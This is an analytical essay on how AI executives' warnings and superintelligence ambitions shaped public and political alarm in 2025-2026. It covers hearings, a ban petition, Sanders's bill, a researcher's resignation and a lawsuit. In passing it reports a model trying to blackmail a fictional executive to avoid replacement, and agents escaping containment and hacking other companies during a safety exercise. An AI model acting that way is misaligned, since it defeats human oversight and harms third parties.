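An experiment could answer the question directly without inventing any quotations. Altman and Bengio both signed the 2023 extinction statement, so researchers could truthfully attribute its 22 words to Altman for one group and to Bengio for another. A third group would read a passage of similar length in which Altman says that OpenAI is building superintelligence.

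| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| A | A passage about something unrelated |
| B | Altman says OpenAI is building superintelligence |
| C | Altman warns of extinction |
| D | Bengio gives the same warning in the same words |
| E | Altman's statement from group B, then Bengio's warning |

Comparing B with D would show whether the company's goal or the advocate's warning alarms people more. Group C would separate the effect of the message (B against C) from the effect of the speaker (C against D). Altman is much more famous than Bengio, and the result might reflect only one man's reputation or one well-written sentence, so researchers should repeat the test with other pairs of signatories and several statements of ambition.

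Group E would show whether the two messages strengthen each other. If talk of building superintelligence frightens only people who know it could be dangerous, E should differ from A by more than the effects of B and D added together.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group, or 7,750 across the five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. This assumes that 45% of people who read the unrelated passage are concerned about extinction, as in YouGov's spring 2026 poll. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 7,750 people. Detecting a combined effect of the same size in group E would take twice as many people in groups A, B, D and E, for a total of about 14,000.

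Participants should answer separate questions about each kind of unease. Altman's statement might raise distrust of the companies while Bengio's warning raises fear of extinction, and a single score could not then be used to judge who "alarmed people more". Participants should also be asked whether they expect the company to succeed, to show whether a weak reaction to its goal came from approval or disbelief.

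A good final measure already exists. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that asked people, without mentioning AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many named AI. Almost anyone would think of AI right after reading about extinction by AI, but asking the question a month later could show whether either message had a lasting effect.

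By late 2026, most participants would already have heard a lot from both sides. If the experiment found no difference, the messages might be equally weak, or people might have absorbed them well before the experiment. Recruiting some people who had heard little about AI would help distinguish these possibilities, although such people were becoming harder to find.

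## How politicians and campaigners used the companies' words

Outside experiments, people often hear AI executives' statements from someone who wants to restrict the executives' companies. Between June 2025 and November 2026, members of Congress, campaigners and lawyers repeatedly quoted executives to argue that AI was dangerous. They mostly quoted warnings and safety pledges, and treated the companies' ambition to build superintelligence as a plan that somebody had to stop.

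### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, two weeks after Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on competition with China. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting machines. He then displayed a remark that reporters had attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist, about wanting to "build a bunker before we release AGI". Krishnamoorthi said people should build safer AI instead of bunkers, and that he was working on a bill to make AGI comply with human values and the laws that apply to humans.

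One of the witnesses, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, used the same remark. He told the committee that America was in a commercial race with China and also in a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He first cited Nobel and Turing Award winners as evidence that people might lose control of advanced AI. He added that Congress might pay attention when the systems' own architects were buying bunkers and "talking about summoning the demon", a phrase Elon Musk used in 2014. Both remarks were public before that June's announcements and expressed fear rather than ambition.

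Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee he thought "powerful AI", Anthropic's preferred term, might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described a test in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He said safety testing could help, but the Republican Neal Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," as *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts. Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The members had just heard from both an advocate and a company, so it is unclear from Johnson's remark which of them was more frightening.

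A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the companies' ambitions more directly in written evidence to a different House committee. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* reported that chief executives expected AGI within two to five years and then planned to build superintelligence, and cited those plans to explain why the most advanced AI was strategically important.

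### Who in Congress took AGI seriously

An inexpensive analysis from January 2026 suggests such interest was still rare in Congress. Its creator had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, search the web for every member's public statements about AI. A second model, GPT-4o, scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on China. Only about 20 members took AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties, but most of the members who worried most about existential risk were Democrats.

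The analysis relied on members' public statements, and Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Some members made the list on thin evidence. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, was on it because he had done a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023. The creator checked some of the results and thought them reasonable, but warned that the scores were noisy. Because the analysis scored members at only one date, it also can't show whether the companies' announcements in 2025 had changed anyone's mind.

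The creator published a short quotation from 20 of these members. Two cited other people's warnings. Debbie Wasserman Schultz referred to experts who were "part of creating this technology", and Don Beyer mentioned Hinton. None of the quotations mentions a company's plan to build superintelligence. This is slight evidence that warnings from people who helped create AI made more of an impression on these members than the companies' ambitions did, though one quotation per member is a very small sample of what they said.

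### The Statement on Superintelligence

Campaigners made the companies' ambition central to their case in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute opened its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the open letter calling for a ban, with a paragraph of context. It wrote that many leading AI companies had "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade" and listed the concerns this had raised, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to extinction.

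Unlike earlier warnings, the institute's argument depended on the companies' ambition. Bostrom warned in 2014 about a machine that nobody was close to building, and the 2023 extinction statement named no company or project. But a petition to ban superintelligence makes little sense unless someone intends to build it, and Altman and Zuckerberg had announced plans to do so.

More than 1,000 people had signed by the launch, according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. They included the computer scientists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Both Bannon, a Trump ally, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed. By July 2026 the institute was reporting 71,390 signatures.

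Signatories gave very different reasons for supporting the ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later-dated copy of the launch announcement, includes statements from many of them. Russell relied on industry warnings, describing superintelligence as a technology that "according to its developers" had a significant chance of causing extinction. Beall brought up the bunkers again. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted AI tools that could help cure diseases. He objected to what he thought the companies really meant by superintelligence, which included AI that would "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". His complaint was about the companies' motives and products, not about AI escaping human control.

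The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone in the institute's poll except the 5% who wanted the fastest possible development, even people who were unsure or happy with ordinary commercial development.

### Sanders holds the companies to their pledges

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. A post about the bill, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, connected it with the institute's statement. Some company leaders had already made conditional offers to slow down. In January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to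 slow down if other countries did.

In the Hugging Face incident in July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. That month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Lichtenberg reported. By 10 August, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures.

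That day, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, urging them to keep their safety pledges. "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words," he wrote in the letter, which Axios published in part in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, Meta had said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely, and OpenAI had said that year that it would "halt further development" under the same condition. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

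These pledges don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of speech. A company that promises to stop if its product becomes too dangerous admits that this could happen, but also says that it will carry on until then. Sanders argued that the summer's incidents had already met the companies' conditions for stopping.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Sanders cited executives' own admissions to justify the bill, writing that if they "acknowledge that they are losing control of their extremely dangerous technology", society should not let them make it more advanced. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

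Sanders overstated what the companies had admitted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each acknowledged incidents in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems, but a company can admit that without believing it is losing control of its technology in general. The following week, it became clear that some of their employees did believe something close to that.

The proposed ban would also cover AGI. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the bill might have banned a product that people could already use.

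### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon was condemning the pursuit of self-improving AI, which Altman had presented as good news.

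Coxon also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives made their fears sound milder in the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but had not called it fake.

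By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with Coxon. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

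None of these estimates was unusual for the industry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Musk had put the risk of AI causing human extinction as high as 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Hubinger's statement was harder to mistake for marketing, because he was a current employee saying that his employer had no plan for the danger.

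Politicians of both parties responded within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, Beyer hoped the warnings would persuade his colleagues to act, and Sanders invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

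Most of these reactions don't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind. Murphy, Lieu, Beyer and Sanders were among the roughly 20 members already identified in the January analysis as taking AGI seriously, and Sanders had announced his ban five days before Coxon resigned. Cruz was not among them, so his response is better evidence that Coxon and Hubinger had reached someone new, though he called for guardrails, which are much weaker than a ban.

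Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September with endorsements from people still working at the companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight, including those from Amodei, Altman and Musk.

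### Why so many people saw Coxon's post

Coxon's post had at least 18 times as many views as Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI, and about 110 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic:

| Researcher | Date | Views on X | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Sharma | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | "The world is in peril" |
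| Coxon | September 2026 | Over 110 million within days | The companies were "gambling with our lives" |

The gap kept growing, and by 13 September paddo put Coxon's total at 169 million views, about 28 times Leike's. Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts", but these were views, and X can count the same person more than once.

Coxon's seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, while Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

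Lichtenberg's main explanation is that opposition to data centres had prepared people to listen. This fits Coxon's case better than Sharma's. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against data centres, while Leike resigned when hardly anyone was polling on them. If this opposition made much difference on its own, Sharma's post should have done better than Leike's, but it did far worse. However, the two counts may cover different lengths of time, and Sharma's message was vaguer.

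The Hugging Face incident is a more promising explanation, because nothing comparable had happened before either of the earlier resignations. Anyone who doubted Coxon could look up a recent case of AI agents attacking another company. The reactions of focus groups that heard about the incident that summer also provide modest support for this explanation.

Hubinger's support probably mattered too. Axios said it made the warning "vastly more explosive", and without it Anthropic could more easily have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee. But Hubinger replied so quickly that the two posts spread almost together, which makes the effect of his support hard to isolate. Hourly view counts might show whether Coxon's post was already spreading unusually fast before the reply, but none have turned up.

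Coxon also wrote a better sentence than Leike did. Leike's best-known line is about a company's priorities, while Coxon's tells readers that someone is risking their lives, though Lichtenberg called the two posts nearly identical. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, which gave journalists another reason to cover Coxon. Some of the gap may be luck, since a post that a few popular accounts share early can start an availability cascade. Three posts are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

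A post can also reach many people without changing general opinion. The Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September, for example, found no rise since March in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

### The lawsuit

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and accused the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A day later, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze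 Frontier AI* (2026).

Other plaintiffs were already asking for similar restrictions. In September, Florida had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sought to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that the models followed human values. Both cases began with complaints that ChatGPT had harmed its users. The nonprofits put much more emphasis on catastrophe, and on what executives had said about it.

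In the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the lawyers quote or cite leaders or documents from all five companies:

- Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He also said that year that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "great companies" would appear in the meantime.
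- Amodei gave his 25% estimate in 2025. Anthropic also told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.
- Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and spoke of "civilization destruction".
- Google DeepMind researchers wrote that AGI could arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".
- Zuckerberg acknowledged "safety concerns", including whether humanity would keep control of superintelligence.

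These quotations vary in how much they reveal. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks to investors, so Anthropic's sentence about insurance is a less voluntary admission than Altman's blog post. Zuckerberg's is mild, and a lawyer for Meta could say it shows that he takes safety seriously. Altman's and Musk's most dramatic remarks date from about a decade ago, long before either man's company had a product like ChatGPT.

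The nonprofits argued that the companies' ambitions were unlawful and cited their warnings as evidence. Bot Mutiny reported that the nonprofits called five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing AGI or superintelligence. An executive who says a technology might kill everyone is only expressing an opinion, but a lawyer can try to treat it as an admission if the executive is also building that technology. Altman's 2015 warning therefore became much more useful to the nonprofits after 2025, when he announced that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence.

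It therefore makes little sense to add the alarm that companies caused to the alarm that advocates caused, because the two overlap. Someone who became frightened after Public Citizen quoted Altman was influenced by both and would be counted twice. Altman's words strengthened the group's case, and the lawsuit brought his 2015 blog post to more people's attention. Influence also ran the other way, since Altman had recommended Bostrom's book in that post.

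Campaigners and politicians chose quotations they expected to persuade judges, colleagues and voters, and seldom chose a promise of abundance. These cases therefore can't show which of the companies' words frightened the public most. Campaigners and politicians also had to believe some of what executives said and reject the rest. The nonprofits' lawyers wrote of the companies' warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," but argued two paragraphs later that the same companies had "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm.

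## The industry's own view of its talk, and the dispute over motives

In 2026, people who built AI, sold it or promoted it for the government complained that the industry was frightening the public. They mostly objected to warnings about jobs and danger, and rarely to promises of superintelligence. Other critics accused the executives who gave these warnings of using them to sell AI.

### Complaints from inside the industry

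David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made the best-known complaint in March 2026. "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," he said of AI chief executives on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* listed the recent remarks he was referring to:

- Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs, and had said he couldn't rule out that Anthropic's model, Claude, was conscious.
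- Altman had said that AI was unpopular but that people would one day pay for it like a utility.
- Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, had said that AI would weaken the economic and political power of highly educated, often female voters who mostly vote Democratic.

None of these remarks is a promise of superintelligence, and Palantir isn't a frontier company. Shortform's *Iran War, Oil Shock, Off Ramps, AI's Revenue Explosion and PR Nightmare* (2026), a summary of the podcast episode, attributes Karp's forecast about voters to Amodei. Listeners could easily make the same mistake and blame one company for what another's chief executive said.

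Sacks had also blamed other people. Roytburg (2025) reported in November that he linked AI's unpopularity to effective altruists, whose movement tries to calculate how to do the most good and funds much AI safety research. In the March episode he also mentioned dystopian portrayals of AI in the media, and professional associations that might be spreading fear to protect their members from competition. Sacks had a policy to defend, since he and President Trump wanted AI to develop without restraints, according to Fortune (2026). Voters who worried about AI were an obstacle to that.

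Sacks pointed out that people in Asia feel better about AI than Americans do. Axios cited a Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. But the report came out in 2025, so the remarks Sacks complained about in March 2026 can't have created the gap.

Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared anti-AI sentiment could drive a "ban AI" movement heading into 2028, and that they felt lost and divided about how to offer a more hopeful message. Their comments are probably better evidence than Sacks's complaint, because executives have little reason to invent an embarrassing fear in a private conversation. But Axios didn't name them or say how many there were, and fearing a backlash doesn't amount to admitting they caused it.

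In April, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, reported his comments a week after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. In a separate attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign opposing data centres. Two violent incidents are weak evidence of general opinion, but they help explain why Lehane thought the matter was urgent.

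Lehane criticised promises as well as warnings. He described one group who said everyone would soon be living in beachside homes and painting watercolours, and another, the "doomers", who had a very dark view of humanity. He objected to the extreme predictions because they hadn't come true, and didn't suggest that the promise of leisure had frightened anyone.

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" that same spring, but reports differ on what he meant. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* linked the charge to Amodei's warning of a "serious employment crisis". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* linked it to Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos, a model reportedly so good at getting past computer security that Anthropic gave only a few partners access. Altman accepted that some safety concerns were real.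 By September he was endorsing Amodei's call to slow AI down, which seems inconsistent with believing that Amodei's warnings were mainly advertising.

### Softer talk about jobs

By June, executives were sounding much gentler about work. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* compared what several of them had said before with what they were saying now:

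| Speaker | Earlier | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (early 2026) | He had said "tasks", which did not mean jobs |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | He was "delighted" to have been wrong about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The aim was technology "such that nobody has to program" (2025) | Scaring people away from software engineering would cause a shortage of engineers |
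| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | It was important to "really be straight up" about who might lose their jobs (2025) | Some of the talk about AI was irresponsible |

Suleyman was right that he had said "tasks". But he was talking about most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants and project managers do at a computer, and few of those workers would have found the distinction reassuring.

The executives may have changed their tone because AI was unpopular, as Gizmodo suspected. Residents had become good at stopping data centres, and Axios cited a count of 48 projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. But anyone who had predicted rapid job losses had an honest reason to become less sure. In a study from February 2026, which Angelo cited, the vast majority of 6,000 executives had seen little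 effect from AI on their companies' operations.

Executives didn't soften their talk about superintelligence in the same way. Zuckerberg still promised it in his August essay, and complained that "the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, thought this was probably a jab at Amodei. Zuckerberg evidently blamed other people's warnings and thought more optimism would solve the problem. A few weeks later, the industry's tone had darkened again, with Amodei, Altman and Musk all calling for a slowdown, this time over the risk of losing control of AI.

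### How much the insiders' complaints prove

Companies can test their messages privately, so their executives may know things about public opinion that outsiders don't. But Sacks, Lehane and Altman offered no such research to support their complaints, and the articles about them mostly cited public polls.

The complaints were also convenient for the people making them. Sacks blamed the chief executives, Altman blamed Anthropic, Huang blamed "doomers", and Zuckerberg blamed other developers. Lehane came closest to accepting some responsibility when he said that OpenAI and the rest of the industry "need to do a much better job" of explaining AI's benefits, but that falls well short of admitting that they had alarmed people.

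The executives' actions are better evidence of what they believed. They stopped predicting mass unemployment, at least for a while, but Zuckerberg continued to promise superintelligence and Huang promoted "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. These would have been strange choices if they had seen private research showing that the goal of superintelligence frightened voters. So it seems likely that insiders thought their warnings about jobs were hurting them but didn't think the same of their ambition to build superintelligence.

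They may have been wrong about this, since someone who has spent years looking forward to superintelligence is probably a poor judge of how it sounds to other people. Wilkins thought the executives were mistaken in treating the problem as a lack of "trust" that better messaging could fix, because people were angry about what AI and data centres were doing to their lives.

### The charge that doom is a sales pitch

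*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), by O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes one of the most detailed cases against the companies' motives. He treats promises and warnings about superintelligence as parts of the same story, in which it is coming whatever anyone does and only the companies building it are fit to handle it. When technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He argues that this story attracts enormous investment and discourages voters from asking whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

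O'Sullivan's best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023. Many employees had joined a company that talked about saving humanity, but they threatened to leave if Altman didn't return. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman came back, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". The episode suggests that commercial interests won when they conflicted with the board's duty to restrain the company. But it doesn't show that the talk of danger was fake, because employees could have believed in the danger and also thought Altman was the best person to deal with it.

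Other critics concentrate on the warnings. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors. Lennard found the timing of the September warnings suspicious, because Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Ball wrote that the industry had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand, so successfully that its leaders now seemed to believe it.

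Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and that careful people like him should build it before someone worse does.

Critics on the right instead suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The interview *David Sacks* (2025), published by a16z, an investment firm with its own stake in AI, accused "certain AI companies" of pushing this strategy. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence was concentrating the industry and making it less transparent.

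Several of these critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. Serazio called such warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and Lennard thought it a waste of time to speculate about what executives believe. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) rejected the idea that the warnings were just marketing, but pointed out that sincere people can be wrong. So evidence that the executives are sincere doesn't answer most of the criticism.

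### Does doom sell, and does it distract?

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, the month after Amodei published his long essay on AI's dangers. The essay didn't scare investors away, but it probably didn't attract them either, since the company's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $14 billion in 14 months, which was reason enough to invest. In September, when the warnings were loudest, AI stocks fell, as Lennard acknowledged. Share prices fall for many reasons, but a successful sales pitch would have raised them.

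The theory that talk of danger sells AI is weaker still for ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found that they were about efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies advertised AI's ability to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If they thought the threat of extinction sold AI to the public, they would presumably have put it in their advertisements. Talk of danger more plausibly helps with investors, journalists and recruits, who may want to be part of something historic. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive whom Axios quoted, said on an industry call that the talk was part fundraising, part companies "justifying their existence", and probably a little ego.

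In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction made people care less about AI's immediate harms. Events in 2026 also suggest that warnings of extinction don't distract people from those harms, since opposition to data centres grew while they were widespread.

O'Sullivan is more concerned with governments, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't test. He notes that President Biden's executive order on AI reserved its strongest obligations for the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce focused on extreme risks, while workers under algorithmic surveillance had to rely on inadequate laws. His worry is reasonable, since officials have limited time. But the order's obligations fell on the leading AI companies, which is an odd result for a strategy that O'Sullivan says requires "minimal regulation". President Trump revoked the order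 in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan published his essay.

The left's and the right's theories also conflict. O'Sullivan thinks the companies talk about doom to avoid regulation, while the accusation in the a16z interview is that some of them are seeking regulation. Different companies might want different things, but the same warning can't easily both prevent regulation and bring it about.

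### Alexander's replies

Alexander gave three arguments in October 2026 against the idea that the warnings are a corporate plot.

In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. The companies could hardly have invented a danger that so many outside researchers take seriously.

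The experts still disagree. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and described the idea of AI escaping human control as "highly contested". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on AI, isn't worried. As Alexander noted, LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, so he is a poor fit for the theory that people spread fear about AI to promote their AI companies.

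Some experts are also less independent than they look. O'Sullivan observed that effective altruist donors fund AI safety research and that the movement encourages its members to take jobs in government and at the leading AI companies. An academic who warns about superintelligence may therefore belong to the same circle as Anthropic staff. The point is fair for safety specialists, but it probably doesn't explain the answers of most of the 1,580 researchers, who had simply presented papers at large AI conferences.

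Alexander also listed people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he wouldn't profit if his statements raised the company's value. He may still have a financial interest in OpenAI, which he joined in 2023 and which pays staff partly in stock. He also became famous overnight and said he might go into independent commentary. But he couldn't have counted on the fame, since similar posts by researchers who left earlier had attracted far less attention.

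Alexander also argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. In 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic and when he didn't yet work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could be made to cooperate. His 2026 proposal for pacing AI development builds on the same idea.

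This is very good evidence that Amodei is sincere. It is less useful for judging OpenAI because, as Seymour pointed out, OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of what others might build. The company was supposed to be the solution, so the warning has always helped to justify it. A long record of concern also can't explain why executives warned more loudly at some times than others, since someone who has believed something for 13 years can still choose a profitable moment to say it.

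Finally, Alexander argued that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Most of what happened in 2026 supports him. If the warnings were meant to make people like AI, they failed badly. The lawyers who wanted to stop the companies from building better models quoted the company leaders' warnings in court, and industry insiders, including Lehane and the anonymous chief executives, thought the public mood was becoming dangerous for business.

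But companies do sometimes follow foolish strategies, and Axios described a version that isn't obviously foolish. A chief executive who makes AI sound immensely powerful may win over investors and business customers immediately, while the harm may come only later, when the company needs public support. Alexander's argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a coordinated plot than against the idea of a habit that benefits each company in the short term.

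The companies almost certainly didn't invent the fear of superintelligence, which Good had written about decades before any of them existed. The fear may have helped them raise money, but there is little evidence that it did.

People who accuse the companies of marketing can have motives too. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups who wanted AI left unregulated were promoting the claim that safety warnings are a "psyop". He conceded that many well-funded groups were working just as hard to spread the warnings.

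### What a suspicious listener concludes

Someone who believes an executive's warning is marketing has less reason to fear AI and more reason to distrust the executive. But believing the warning is sincere may not restore much trust.

In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He argued that if AI companies believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, they should stop building them immediately, and that if they don't believe it, they are exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. A reader who accepts this argument will think badly of the companies either way, but will fear AI more only if the warnings seem true.

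The companies usually answer that a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones. Alexander has defended a version of this, in which the more responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that this is functionally the same as a much cruder plan for one side to dominate the technology. He also wrote that people who believe the danger is only a few years away will naturally ask whether the builders are "some kind of death cult" when they learn that the builders believe it too and are still going at full speed. To such people, a sincere warning is more frightening than a cynical one, because it means that the company sees the danger and intends to carry on.

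People don't always separate their fear of AI from their distrust of the companies building it. One commenter on Newport's post, a self-described layperson, suspected that companies were playing with people's anxieties for profit, and hoped that another commenter, who had dismissed the panic as hysteria, was right. They still worried, half jokingly, about being "turned into gray goo" before they could retire. They were also "really sick of being promised" a technological singularity that most regular people didn't want. This is only one comment, but it is a rare case of someone saying unprompted that they resent the promise itself.

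The September polls by Politico and Quinnipiac also suggest that many Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were sincere but distrusted the leaders. A pollster could find out whether suspicion reduces fear by asking people whether they think the warnings are sincere or marketing, and then how worried they are about extinction.

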